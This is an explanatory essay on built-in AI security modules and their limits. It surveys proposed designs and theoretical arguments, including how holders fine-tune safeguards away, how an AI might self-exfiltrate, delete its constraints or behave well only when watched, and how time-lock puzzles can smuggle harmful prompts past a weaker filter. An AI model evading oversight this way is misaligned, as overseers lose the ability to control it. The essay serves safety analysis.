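# Security modules built into AI systems: can they protect people from machines and machines from people?

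## What a built-in security module is and what it would have to withstand

A built-in security module is a distinct part of an AI system meant to block forbidden actions, whether by the system or against it. It should protect people from the machine, for example by stopping a robot from injuring its owner or a chatbot from helping a stranger plan a poisoning. It should also protect the machine from people who would steal, alter or abuse it. These tasks overlap, since a machine that someone has altered may go on to hurt people. They can also conflict, because a machine that resists interference may resist its rightful owner too.

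Researchers more often use the terms "safeguards" or "guardrails", which also cover company policies and the monitoring of customers. A security module in the narrower sense has to work from inside the AI system.

### Asimov's three laws

The best-known early statement of both tasks comes from fiction. In Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942), an engineer recites the three rules built most deeply into every robot's brain. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The first rule protects people from the machine, and the third protects the machine.

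It protects the machine rather weakly, though. Obedience ranks above self-preservation, and the law of obedience covers orders from any human being, not just the owner. Taken literally, the law would let a thief steal the robot by ordering it to come along.

The plot shows what happens when a manufacturer tries to strengthen that protection. The robot Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers have turned up its self-preservation. An engineer casually orders it to fetch selenium from a pool where volcanic gas corrodes iron. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong aversion to danger balance, and Speedy runs in circles for hours while the equipment that keeps the two men alive decays. They try adding more of the gas, but this only shifts the point of balance. One of them finally breaks the deadlock by walking out into lethal sunlight, because the ban on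 letting humans come to harm overrides everything else. Without any attack on the robot, its makers' reasonable wish to protect a costly asset made it useless to the people who depended on it.

The story also has a cruder safeguard. Some older robots at the station cannot walk unless a human rides on their shoulders, a restriction from when the makers were fighting a ban on robots on Earth. Yet when the engineer is in danger, his old robot walks out without a rider and ignores his order to stop. The rule against harm outranks the need for a rider, so the interlock stops working once the robot judges that somebody is at risk.

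In most later stories in the series, nobody could remove the laws because roboticists could not design a working brain without them. No AI system in use today has that guarantee.

### Where a module can sit

A household robot might cook, carry laundry and help an elderly man out of his chair. The model that controls it could be one its owner downloaded, running on a computer inside the robot. Such a model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns camera images and spoken requests into words and movements. Kimi K3, the largest openly downloadable language model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and an inspector who looked through them would find no written rules.

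A security module can be built into the model's weights. The developer trains the model on examples of refusal until it declines, say, to lock a child in the cellar. Every copy of the model then has the same restraint.

A security module can also sit in the software around the model. An ordinary program may compare each movement command with limits on speed and force before the motors receive it. The software may also pass each request or output through a classifier, a second model that labels it as allowed or forbidden.

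The remaining place is secure hardware, meaning a chip, or part of one, built to keep secrets and enforce rules even against someone who has the device in hand. In the robot, it could cap the current to the motors, prevent a model from starting without the maker's digital signature, or keep the weights encrypted so that a thief could not get a usable copy from a stolen robot.

Published designs mix these places in various ways because each has different strengths and weaknesses. A chip that caps motor current measures only current, so it can stop a crushing grip but can't stop the machine from serving a cup of tea with the wrong pills in it. The model has the information to recognise the pills, but its restraint is much harder to inspect than the chip's.

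### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

How much a module has to withstand depends heavily on who has the weights. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or another provider. Customers send requests over a network and receive answers, but not the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

Open-source AI must offer more than that. The Open Source Initiative, a body that defines open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must also release the code that processed the data and trained and ran the model, and enough detail about the training data for others to recreate the system. Many models that companies advertise as open source don't meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with a licence that forbids some uses, and Meta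 did not disclose where the training data came from.

The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters less for a security module than one might expect, because someone can remove a safeguard with the weights alone. The training code and data may make this easier. A licence clause against removal deters only people who are concerned about legal action.

A holder is anyone who has a full copy of a model or physical possession of a device. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a full copy of the weights allows. The simplest thing a holder can do is leave the external safeguards switched off. Even if the developer ships a good filter with the model, the holder decides which programs run. The robot's owner, for example, can start the model without the movement checker.

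Someone who holds the model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to put restraint into the weights, but AI Frontiers' opinion article *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* points out that the training process that embeds guardrails can also remove them. Fine-tuning for that purpose is one form of tampering, which means any change to a model's weights or internal activity that stops its safeguards from working. Experiments have measured how much effort this takes, which determines how much protection a module in the weights can offer.

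Only people with the weights can change them or interfere with the model's internal states while it runs, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), so a customer of a hosted model can do neither. The fine-tuning services that some providers sell are a partial exception. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated tampering through such services, but the provider runs the training and can monitor it.

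Hosting also makes mistakes reversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open weights have "no undo button". The developer also cannot watch what holders of the weights do. A hosting provider can attach watermarks or other labels to everything its model generates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a holder can run the model without them. A holder can also fine-tune away any labelling built into the weights.

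Most people who download a model will probably never remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But one skilled person can publish an altered copy, and others then need only download it. The same report adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar hosted ones.

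Holders can get models nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models several months behind, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and shrinking. If that continues, a safeguard that works only on hosted models will provide months of protection at any given level of capability.

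### Four opponents

The module in the household robot may face four quite different opponents.

The AI system itself is one threat the module would have to withstand. If the module blocks the shortest route to completing a task, the model may search for another. A sufficiently capable system might even copy its own weights to an outside computer, which AI Frontiers calls self-exfiltration. The copy would leave behind any module built into the robot's software or hardware.

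The ordinary user talks to the robot and presses its buttons. Ordinary users include a dinner guest who tries to talk the robot into something dangerous, and nearly every customer of a hosted model. They may be clever and persistent, but they work from outside, through whatever channels the designer left open.

A thief starts with less access than the user and has to gain more, either by stealing the robot or by breaking into a computer that stores the weights. The module has its best chance of protecting the system before the theft succeeds. Afterwards the thief is a holder, though he holds only the device if encryption has kept the weights unreadable.

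An attacker who has a full copy of the model is the hardest to withstand. He can work in private for as long as he likes, and if an attempt to strip the safeguards ruins the model, he can restore his copy and try again. If the model is downloadable, the attacker could be the robot's owner or someone who owns no robot.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, addressed an earlier version of this problem. It distinguished external attackers, who must first gain access to a system, from the "malicious user", who already has it. Anderson's panel judged that defences against outsiders were broadly adequate, but that most systems had no adequate defence against malicious users. Anderson also noted that the danger rises with how directly a user can program the machine. Somebody confined to set queries can still probe for flaws with nonsensical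 commands, while somebody with full programming rights has nearly every tool an attacker could want. The user of a hosted model is close to the first case, while a holder has even more power than the second because he controls the whole computer.

### Anderson's three tests

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it relied on the operating system to keep them apart. Operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory. A flaw almost anywhere could therefore give access to everything on the machine, and nobody could check all the code. Anderson reports a number of successful break-ins to systems whose makers had added security afterwards or had claimed their systems were secure because they had fixed all the known bugs.

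His remedy, which drew on earlier work by Butler Lampson and others, was the reference monitor. This is a single component that stands between programs and everything they might touch. When a program tries to write to a file, the monitor looks up the user on whose behalf the program is running, checks whether that user may write to that file, and allows or blocks the attempt. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that does this job:

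- It must always be invoked. The check applies to every program, the operating system included. In the robot this means every movement command, whether it comes from the model, a maintenance mode or an app on the owner's phone.
- It must be tamperproof. Anderson thought this self-evident, because if a program or a person can alter the mechanism, nobody can vouch for it.
- It must be small enough to verify. Analysts have to be able to show, by exhaustive testing if necessary, that it is complete and correct.

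These conditions are hard for AI to meet, and each place where a module can sit has trouble with at least one of them. Restraint in the weights is mixed in with billions or trillions of numbers that the robot also uses for cooking, so it is far from small, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain them. A checker in the surrounding software can be small, but whoever controls the computer can choose not to run it. A chip does best on size and resistance to tampering, but it governs only the device it sits in and has no control over weights copied to another computer.

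Verification is a further difficulty, because showing that a mechanism is correct requires an exact statement of what it should do. Anderson wanted a formal model of security before design began. Access rights are suited to this because they can be written as a table of users and files, unlike a rule such as "Do not injure a human being." A module that enforces a narrow rule, such as a cap on grip force, can stay small. As the rule gets closer to a general ban on harm, the module needs something like the model's own understanding of the world, and a classifier with that understanding is another large neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

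Anderson's reference monitor dealt with malicious users, but he explicitly left physical security to existing methods. He assumed an attacker who could program the machine but not take possession of it. Where equipment might be captured, as with computers in the field, he looked to encryption or rapid erasure of the data and did not expect a monitor to withstand the enemy. Physical protection was expensive even on friendly ground, where securing the encryption equipment at a terminal could cost many times the price of the equipment. The owner of a household robot does possess the machine and can open its case at any time, and anyone with an internet connection and enough storage can download the model that drives it.

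## The designs that have been proposed

Four published designs put a separate checker between an AI system and the world, so that safety doesn't depend only on the restraint the model learned in training. The checker may be a second neural network, a set of written rules or a piece of hardware. Only the two hardware designs seriously address the case Anderson set aside, in which the attacker has physical possession of the machine.

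### The artificial conscience

An artificial conscience is a morality module that works separately from the agent it restrains. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent proposes possible actions, the module scores each one, and the harmful ones are discarded. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, favours this design partly because tests may miss an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching. He compares such an agent to the Volkswagen cars whose software cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. A conscience stays in place after the tests, so it could block a harmful action that the agent had held back during them.

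An early version ran in text adventure games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 games from the 1980s in which the player types commands, reads what happens and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months labelling every morally significant action in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. They rated the severity of harmful actions from one to three, with murder at three, theft at two and attempted theft at one. In solutions written by expert players, 17.2% of the moves that earned points were immoral.

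The player in the experiment was an existing AI agent called CALM. Its language model suggests commands that suit the scene, and another network learns from experience how many points each command is likely to lead to. This estimate, written Q(c, a) for action a in context c, determines what the agent does. The researchers added a conscience, a further network that had learned from a collection of everyday moral judgements to rate short descriptions of conduct. It received each command as a first-person sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and returned a score f(a) for how immoral the action was. The agent then used a corrected estimate:

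Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) is above a fixed threshold, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise.

A deduction of ten is large enough to work as a ban in nearly all cases, but if every suggested command scores as immoral, the agent still picks one.

The conscience reduced the total severity of the agent's harmful actions by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 per game session. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its results table.) Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. The agent's progress hardly changed: it earned 3.64% of the available points with the conscience and 3.68% without it.

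The researchers also replaced the conscience with the students' own labels, which amounts to using a perfect judge, and harm dropped to 0.13. So the blocking works when the judgement is right, and most of the harm that remained with the original conscience came from its mistakes. It got only 63.4% of the questions right on a hard test of everyday morality. It used a 2019 network design, and its accuracy is probably the easiest part of the scheme to improve.

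The researchers also tested an alternative to a separate module. Instead of filtering the agent's commands, they deducted points during training whenever it acted immorally, which is closer to how developers put restraint into a model's weights. Even with perfect labels, this left harm at 1.26, nearly ten times the level with the filter. However, the deduction was fixed at half a point, and a larger one might have worked better.

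The finding that the conscience barely lowered the agent's score is weaker than it looks, because the agent played very poorly. An agent that could finish these games would have to choose between points and morals much more often, since about one in six of the experts' scoring moves was immoral. The conscience also received only the command, with no description of the scene. "I take the lamp" may be theft, depending on whose lamp it is. If a household robot with this module proposed "I serve the tea", the module could not detect the wrong pills in the cup.

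The agent also had no means of attacking the module. Hendrycks supports the conscience only if it is robust enough to stop the agent from destroying it, and he leaves open how to achieve that. He concludes that internal safety mechanisms are necessary but not sufficient. Some critics think a separate conscience is the wrong kind of solution for a capable system, however accurate the conscience becomes. The design offers no protection against a holder, because the conscience is a program that he can leave switched off.

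Whoever chooses the training examples determines the rules of the robot's conscience, and nobody can find those rules by inspecting the finished network. A user who wanted to know whether the conscience permits white lies would have to test it.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the rules out instead. In the late 2000s he designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe bounds. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that armies train human soldiers to obey the laws of war and that their robots must obey them too. The governor is the first of four architectures in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, according to a summary by Just Security.

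The governor sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the hardware that does it. It examines only lethal actions. When the robot proposes one, the governor turns the sensor data and mission orders into simple logical statements, for instance that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, or that the target is close to a cultural landmark. It then checks these statements against prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and against obligations to attack, which come from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected damage is proportionate.

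To test proportionality, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders and buildings. A table sets how much harm is acceptable for a target of a given military importance. If no combination passes, the robot holds its fire and resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule prevented it from firing. Because inaction is the default, this design is safer than the one in the text games, where the agent always had to choose a command.

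Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone. They set the drone's own software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the attack because the table allowed some civilian harm for a target of that importance.

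These scenarios show that the logic produces the intended answer, but not that a real drone would behave lawfully. The team invented the damage figures and the table of acceptable harm for the demonstration, and the simulator supplied the facts. Arkin acknowledged making the major assumption that a robot can tell combatants from civilians and judge how certain it is. He expected technology to make this possible. If it doesn't, the governor will apply its rules correctly to false information. For example, its rule against attacking civilians won't protect a farmer whom the vision system has labelled a soldier.

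Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, doubts in *LAWS and the Law* that better sensors would be enough. He argues that following law is much harder than people tend to realise, because rules come in very different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them takes what he calls global reasoning, which roughly means that anything the agent knows might turn out to matter. In the cemetery case, for example, the rule that saved the mourners was about a type of place and did not take the funeral into account. Somebody would have to anticipate each such fact and write a rule for it, or else give the governor a much broader understanding of the world, which would make the governor hard to verify.

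*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a way to assess whether a weapon is legally and ethically ready for use. The need for such an assessment suggests that having a governor isn't enough to show that a weapon is ready.

The military sets the rules. Changing the rules that encode the laws of war requires two-key permission, while the rules of engagement vary with the mission. Operators can also override the governor through a component that Arkin calls the responsibility advisor. The design restrains the robot but does little to restrain its owner, because an army that wanted to ignore the laws of war could rewrite the rules or leave the governor out.

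### Watchdogs, key safes and a global shutdown

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, assume a far stronger opponent. This is a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people in most respects, which can rewrite any software and steal any encryption key that an ordinary processor handles. Yampolskiy had argued earlier that nobody can control an AI that modifies itself. He and Wittkotter now argue that this is true of safeguards inside the AI's own code, but that safeguards in the machines around it could still work. So they propose moving the security functions off the main processor.

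The key safe is hardware that stores encryption keys. Keys never leave it in readable form, and separate circuits do the encrypting and decrypting. The designers treat any key the main processor has used as stolen. Each service also has many equivalent keys and gives any one key safe only a few of them, so that a device can be detected if it uses a key it shouldn't have. This design is incompatible with the way websites and browsers exchange keys today, so the internet's security protocols would have to change.

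The watchdogs are small computers on the data bus, the connection through which the main processor exchanges data with its drives and network card. Each watchdog keeps instructions and data on separate paths, so nothing it inspects can run on it as a program. One guards stored software by computing a fingerprint of each program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with a list from a trusted server. Unknown programs don't load. Other watchdogs control access to the user's files, look for suspicious network traffic, or freeze the main processor for a millisecond to examine its memory. They report violations to outside recorders without alerting the software on the main processor. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think owners could fit watchdogs to most existing computers through a cable or connector.

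Most of this checks where a program came from and whether anyone has changed it. It gives little indication of what an approved program will do next, so it wouldn't stop the robot from serving the tea. A list of approved programs also wouldn't reveal that someone had fine-tuned away a model's refusals, because the weights of today's AI models are data files that an ordinary, approved program loads. The watchdog could fingerprint the weights too, but then somebody would have to approve every altered version of every open-weight model, and whoever kept the list would decide what people may run.

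The last part of the scheme is a worldwide shutdown. Every device would contain a receiver for a "Kill-ASI" signal, sent by radio or over the internet. A dead-man switch would trigger the same response if a regular all-clear message failed to arrive. In either case, the device would enter a safe mode in which its owner could still use it but the AI could not. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want every country to make the receiver compulsory in new devices and to allow devices without one to be destroyed in an emergency. AI systems that cooperate could leave backups in protected "shelters", so that a shutdown need not be permanent for them. The threat of the signal is supposed to deter the others.

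They concede that detecting a superintelligence on unprepared devices is most likely impossible. It might also plant flaws in the watchdogs' chips during design, so they propose open hardware designs that many experts can inspect. They think its easiest way to escape would be to persuade people to abandon the shutdown system.

A critic who published a point-by-point reply to Wittkotter's companion paper on the kill switch considered the whole scheme hopeless. His objections (or hers) fall under four heads:

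- **Detection.** A superintelligence would act openly only once it was confident that human knowledge of it no longer posed much of a threat. By then the signal would come too late.
- **Deception.** Encryption protects a message only between the point where a device encrypts it and the point where another decrypts it. The people at either end can be tricked, and a stolen key safe will go on decrypting whatever the thief feeds it.
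- **Unreachable devices.** Nobody can send an erase command to an unplugged hard drive, a sheet of paper or a forgotten gadget that once counted a farmer's sheep. The essentials of an AI design might fit on a postcard.
- **Coordination.** Most of the world would have to agree to let someone wipe its computers, while a persuasive adversary argued against it. A civilisation competent enough to arrange this would not have released the dangerous AI to begin with.

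These objections weaken the signal much more than the watchdog. The detection objection applies to the signal because somebody has to decide to send it, whereas a watchdog checks every program it encounters, even if nobody suspects a superintelligence. The unreachable devices are also nearly fatal for the signal, which fails if one usable copy survives. They make no difference to a watchdog in a household robot, which protects that robot regardless of what is on devices elsewhere.

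Both designs are vulnerable to deception. An adversary could fake the all-clear message, talk officials out of sending the shutdown, or persuade whoever keeps the list of approved programs to add a bad one. Stealing the key safe is a direct attack on the module, since the thief can use its keys freely even though they may stay secret.

How serious the coordination problem is depends on whom the module is meant to protect. An owner who wants to keep malware out of his robot can install a watchdog without waiting for anyone else. But if the purpose is to stop owners from running a dangerous model, every computer that could run the model needs a watchdog, because anyone who wants to run it will choose a computer without one. The module then needs the same worldwide agreement as the signal.

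The critic also said that defenders have most of the advantages when they confine an AI in a carefully built box, but lose them if they have to hunt one that has already spread across the world's computers. This comparison favours modules in general.

### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also assume a superintelligent adversary but rely on mathematics to contain it. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. They propose devices that act only after checking a proof that the action meets the device's rules.

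The rules are written as a formal specification, precise enough for a machine to reason about. An AI that nobody needs to trust writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. Computer scientists call this combination proof-carrying code. Secure hardware in the device runs a proof checker, and the device does not operate if the check fails. Tegmark and Omohundro call this arrangement a "provable contract" and describe hardware controlled by one as "provably compliant". They also propose meta-contracts, which would govern how the rules can be changed, for example by a specified voting procedure.

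The scheme relies on proofs being quick and mechanical to check, even though finding one can take an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of about 300 lines of code that can verify proofs in all of mainstream mathematics. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the AI or the proof. The scheme meets Anderson's demand for a small mechanism better than any other design proposed for AI.

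The controller of the household robot's arm might hold a rule about maximum grip force, and the model would send each planned movement with a proof that it stays within the limit. The same kind of check could be used at many points. Tegmark and Omohundro place one at each stage of a bioterrorism plot. The chips in a data centre would not run uncertified AI programs, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drone meant to spread the virus would run without a proof of safety. Their list of applications includes licensing built into AI chips.

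This design deals with openly released models more directly than the other three. Someone who has the weights can change them freely, but still needs a machine to run them on and other machines to act through. If those machines require proofs, the altered model can do only what their rules permit. As with the watchdog, this works only if the person has no other machine to use. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global industry standard that binds every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. They compare it to drug approval, in that society would agree on the safety standards, which the hardware would then enforce automatically.

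These rules would also make development harder. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems running under them would mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify, though they call this expectation controversial. Researchers would have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, using AI tools that were at an early stage when the two wrote. Without that step, a neural network could still propose actions together with proofs, as in the robot arm example, but nobody could certify the network as a whole.

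They go further and claim that only proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof can fail in some way, and that a powerful enough adversary may well find it. This is right for a machine with an exact description. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the proof in practice, and it applies only to the description. If the description leaves out something about the physical device, an attack can succeed even when the proof of safety is valid.

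Physical devices are hard to describe completely. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a chip in which one hidden capacitor served as a back door. They say most of the hardware problem still needs research: bounding the errors in physical models, proving that a device will detect every physically possible attack, and building sensors whose readings others can trust. A device might erase its keys when it senses tampering, but they note that an attacker could then disable it just by triggering the erasure. The dead-man switch in the global shutdown scheme has the same weakness, since anyone who can block the all-clear message can trigger the shutdown.

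The more common objection is that nobody knows how to state "don't harm humans" precisely enough for a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro list as an open problem which Asimov-style laws anyone could make that precise. They answer that work can start with requirements that are fairly easy to specify, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. Proving that would already remove one route to disaster. In a later exchange with a critic, Omohundro described his aim as making infrastructure safe against attack by AI, which is a much narrower goal than proving that an AI will behave well.

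That answer is convincing as a research plan, but it gives up much of the original promise. The provable rules would be ones such as force limits, access rights and permitted locations. These are worth having, but like the chip that caps motor current, they would not stop the robot from serving the tea. Omohundro's critic added that a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this might be a huge problem, since his end state requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then would be the most dangerous.

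### The designs against Anderson's tests

The table scores the four designs, as their authors describe them, on the conditions that Anderson set for a reference monitor.

| Design | Always invoked | Tamperproof | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial conscience | Partly: it scores every action, but a holder can run the agent without it | No: its robustness against the agent is a condition still to be met | No: it is a neural network |
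| Ethical governor | Partly: it checks lethal actions only, and operators can override it | Partly: two-key permission protects some rules, but not against someone who controls the computer | Partly: the rules are readable, the vision system behind them is not |
| Watchdog and key safe | Partly: it covers devices that have one | Partly: strong against software, doubtful against a thief with the device | Partly: a fingerprint check is simple, the worldwide lists and signals are not |
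| Provably compliant hardware | Partly: it covers compliant devices | Unknown: proof against physical attack is an open problem | Partly: the checker is tiny, the model of the physical world is not |

These papers show fairly well how the parts of a module fit together and what has to be true for it to work, and they identify several of the weak points. But none of the four proposals includes a test in which a capable opponent attacks a working version, so their effectiveness has not been shown. The text-game agent never tried to get rid of its conscience, and no enemy tried to fool the simulated drone's sensors.

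## Theoretical arguments for and against

Without such tests, much of the dispute about these designs is theoretical. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. That conclusion concerns only full control, and most arguments against built-in modules likewise show at best that a module can't be perfect. They don't settle how useful an imperfect module would be.

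### Against an added conscience

An early objection to a separate conscience came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, denied that the task was to create "an extra conscience module that constrains the AI despite its preferences". They thought the challenge was to find, among all the minds that people could build, one that prefers to be friendly. The reasoning goes like this:

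1. An AI that pursues a goal has reason to remove whatever stands in its way.
2. A module that blocks what the AI would otherwise do stands in its way.
3. A superintelligence would be better at defeating the module than people are at protecting it.
4. So no module can hold a superintelligence that would rather do what the module forbids.

MIRI's 2013 *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which may not reflect the group's present view, says an AI might escape a built-in constraint by deleting the code that contains it, building new machines without it, or tricking people into removing it. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox add that a safety mechanism would have to keep working through thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They conclude that the AI "must want to cooperate".

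Yudkowsky and colleagues use the example of Gandhi to explain why such a preference would last. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI with good goals would likewise keep them when it rewrote its own code, provided it could foresee the effects of the change.

The argument is persuasive for a superintelligence with the wrong goals. It is much weaker for a less capable AI, which may well be worse at defeating the module than people are at protecting it. Yampolskiy and Fox accept this, calling confinement a stopgap that may be useful until superhuman intelligence arrives. Similarly, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, count confinement among the most promising medium-term options, but for the long term they prefer AI that learns human values or has a human-like design.

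MIRI's alternative is also hard to implement. The FAQ concedes that many AI designs, including neural networks, have no "slot" where a designer could put a goal such as friendliness. It illustrates the problem of learned goals with a parable about a network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Today's leading models are neural networks, so anyone who shares these doubts should expect these models' goals to be somewhat wrong, which is a reason to want a second check.

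A separate safety module can help even when a robot's goals are right. A well-meaning robot may misread the label on a pill bottle, and it has no motive to resist a module that catches the mistake. (The off-switch game is a mathematical model of when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it.) Suppose the robot's model itself fails to stop one dangerous action in 100, and the module misses one in ten of those. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through. But if both learned from similar examples, they will tend to miss the same things, and at worst the module adds nothing. A different kind of module, such as one that limits grip force, may therefore be more useful than a second, similar network.

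The Gandhi example also fails when the opponent is a person. Gandhi can refuse the pill, but someone who holds a model can retrain it without its consent. Fine-tuning can change a preference for friendliness as easily as any other trained restraint. Good goals might therefore protect an AI from changes it would make itself, but not from changes made by others.

### Undecidability

A more mathematical objection is that no program can reliably determine whether another program will do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) derives this from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

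Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a tester that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code, continues for ever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it won't. The tester is wrong either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

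Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting tester:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether program R, given input D, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, harms somebody.
3. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops. Checking it for harm therefore reveals whether T stops:

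   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

4. No method can do this for every T and I, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

They extend the argument from programs in general to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof is sound, but *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, disputes what follows from it. It points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers only need to know about the one they are going to run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem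 can still be proved. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, but they think a superintelligence under such restrictions would be no use against epidemics or poverty. In the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they also cite the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most a program of a given size can write before it stops. At the time, no one had managed to analyse about 40 programs with only five internal states. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This supports CSER's point that people can settle particular cases, though it took decades for programs far simpler than any AI.

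A larger gap in the theorem is that it doesn't rule out security modules that also stop some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A more restrictive module could, for instance, simulate each program for up to a million steps and approve only those that finish within the limit and do no harm. If the simulation is accurate, this module always reaches a decision and never approves a harmful program, but it also rejects every harmless program that needs more than a million steps. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware works on the same principle, since it blocks anything without a valid proof.

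Refusing every action that hasn't been shown to be safe makes a system less useful. A robot that won't hand over a cup until it has verified the contents will never serve the wrong pills, but its owner may go without the right ones. Refusing by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this trade-off between security and usability, and accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero.

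A module also needn't predict a program's whole future if it can intervene when the program acts. The proof uses an explicit operation that harms people, and a reference monitor could block that operation whenever a program called it. But real harmful actions, such as serving tea with the wrong pills, are seldom explicitly marked as harmful. The monitor would still have to recognise them, which is hard for reasons that have little to do with the halting problem.

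### Filters weaker than the model

Most filters in use are smaller and need less computing power than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show why this is a weakness. They consider a powerful, untrusted model with a filter that screens its prompts. The filter's builders can test prompts on the model but cannot look inside it. The filter must also let innocent prompts through almost always, since one that blocked everything would be useless.

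Their main result depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number and t is large. The solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in a row. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

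The argument then runs as follows:

1. A sender can encrypt a harmful request so that only the solution to a time-lock puzzle unlocks it.
2. The sender can disguise the puzzle and the encrypted request as an innocent prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the encrypted material, which looks random, can take the place of those random choices.
3. Some possible model would recover the puzzle, solve it, and carry out the request.
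4. A filter that runs much faster than the model hasn't time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.
5. So for some models no such filter can block all harmful prompts.

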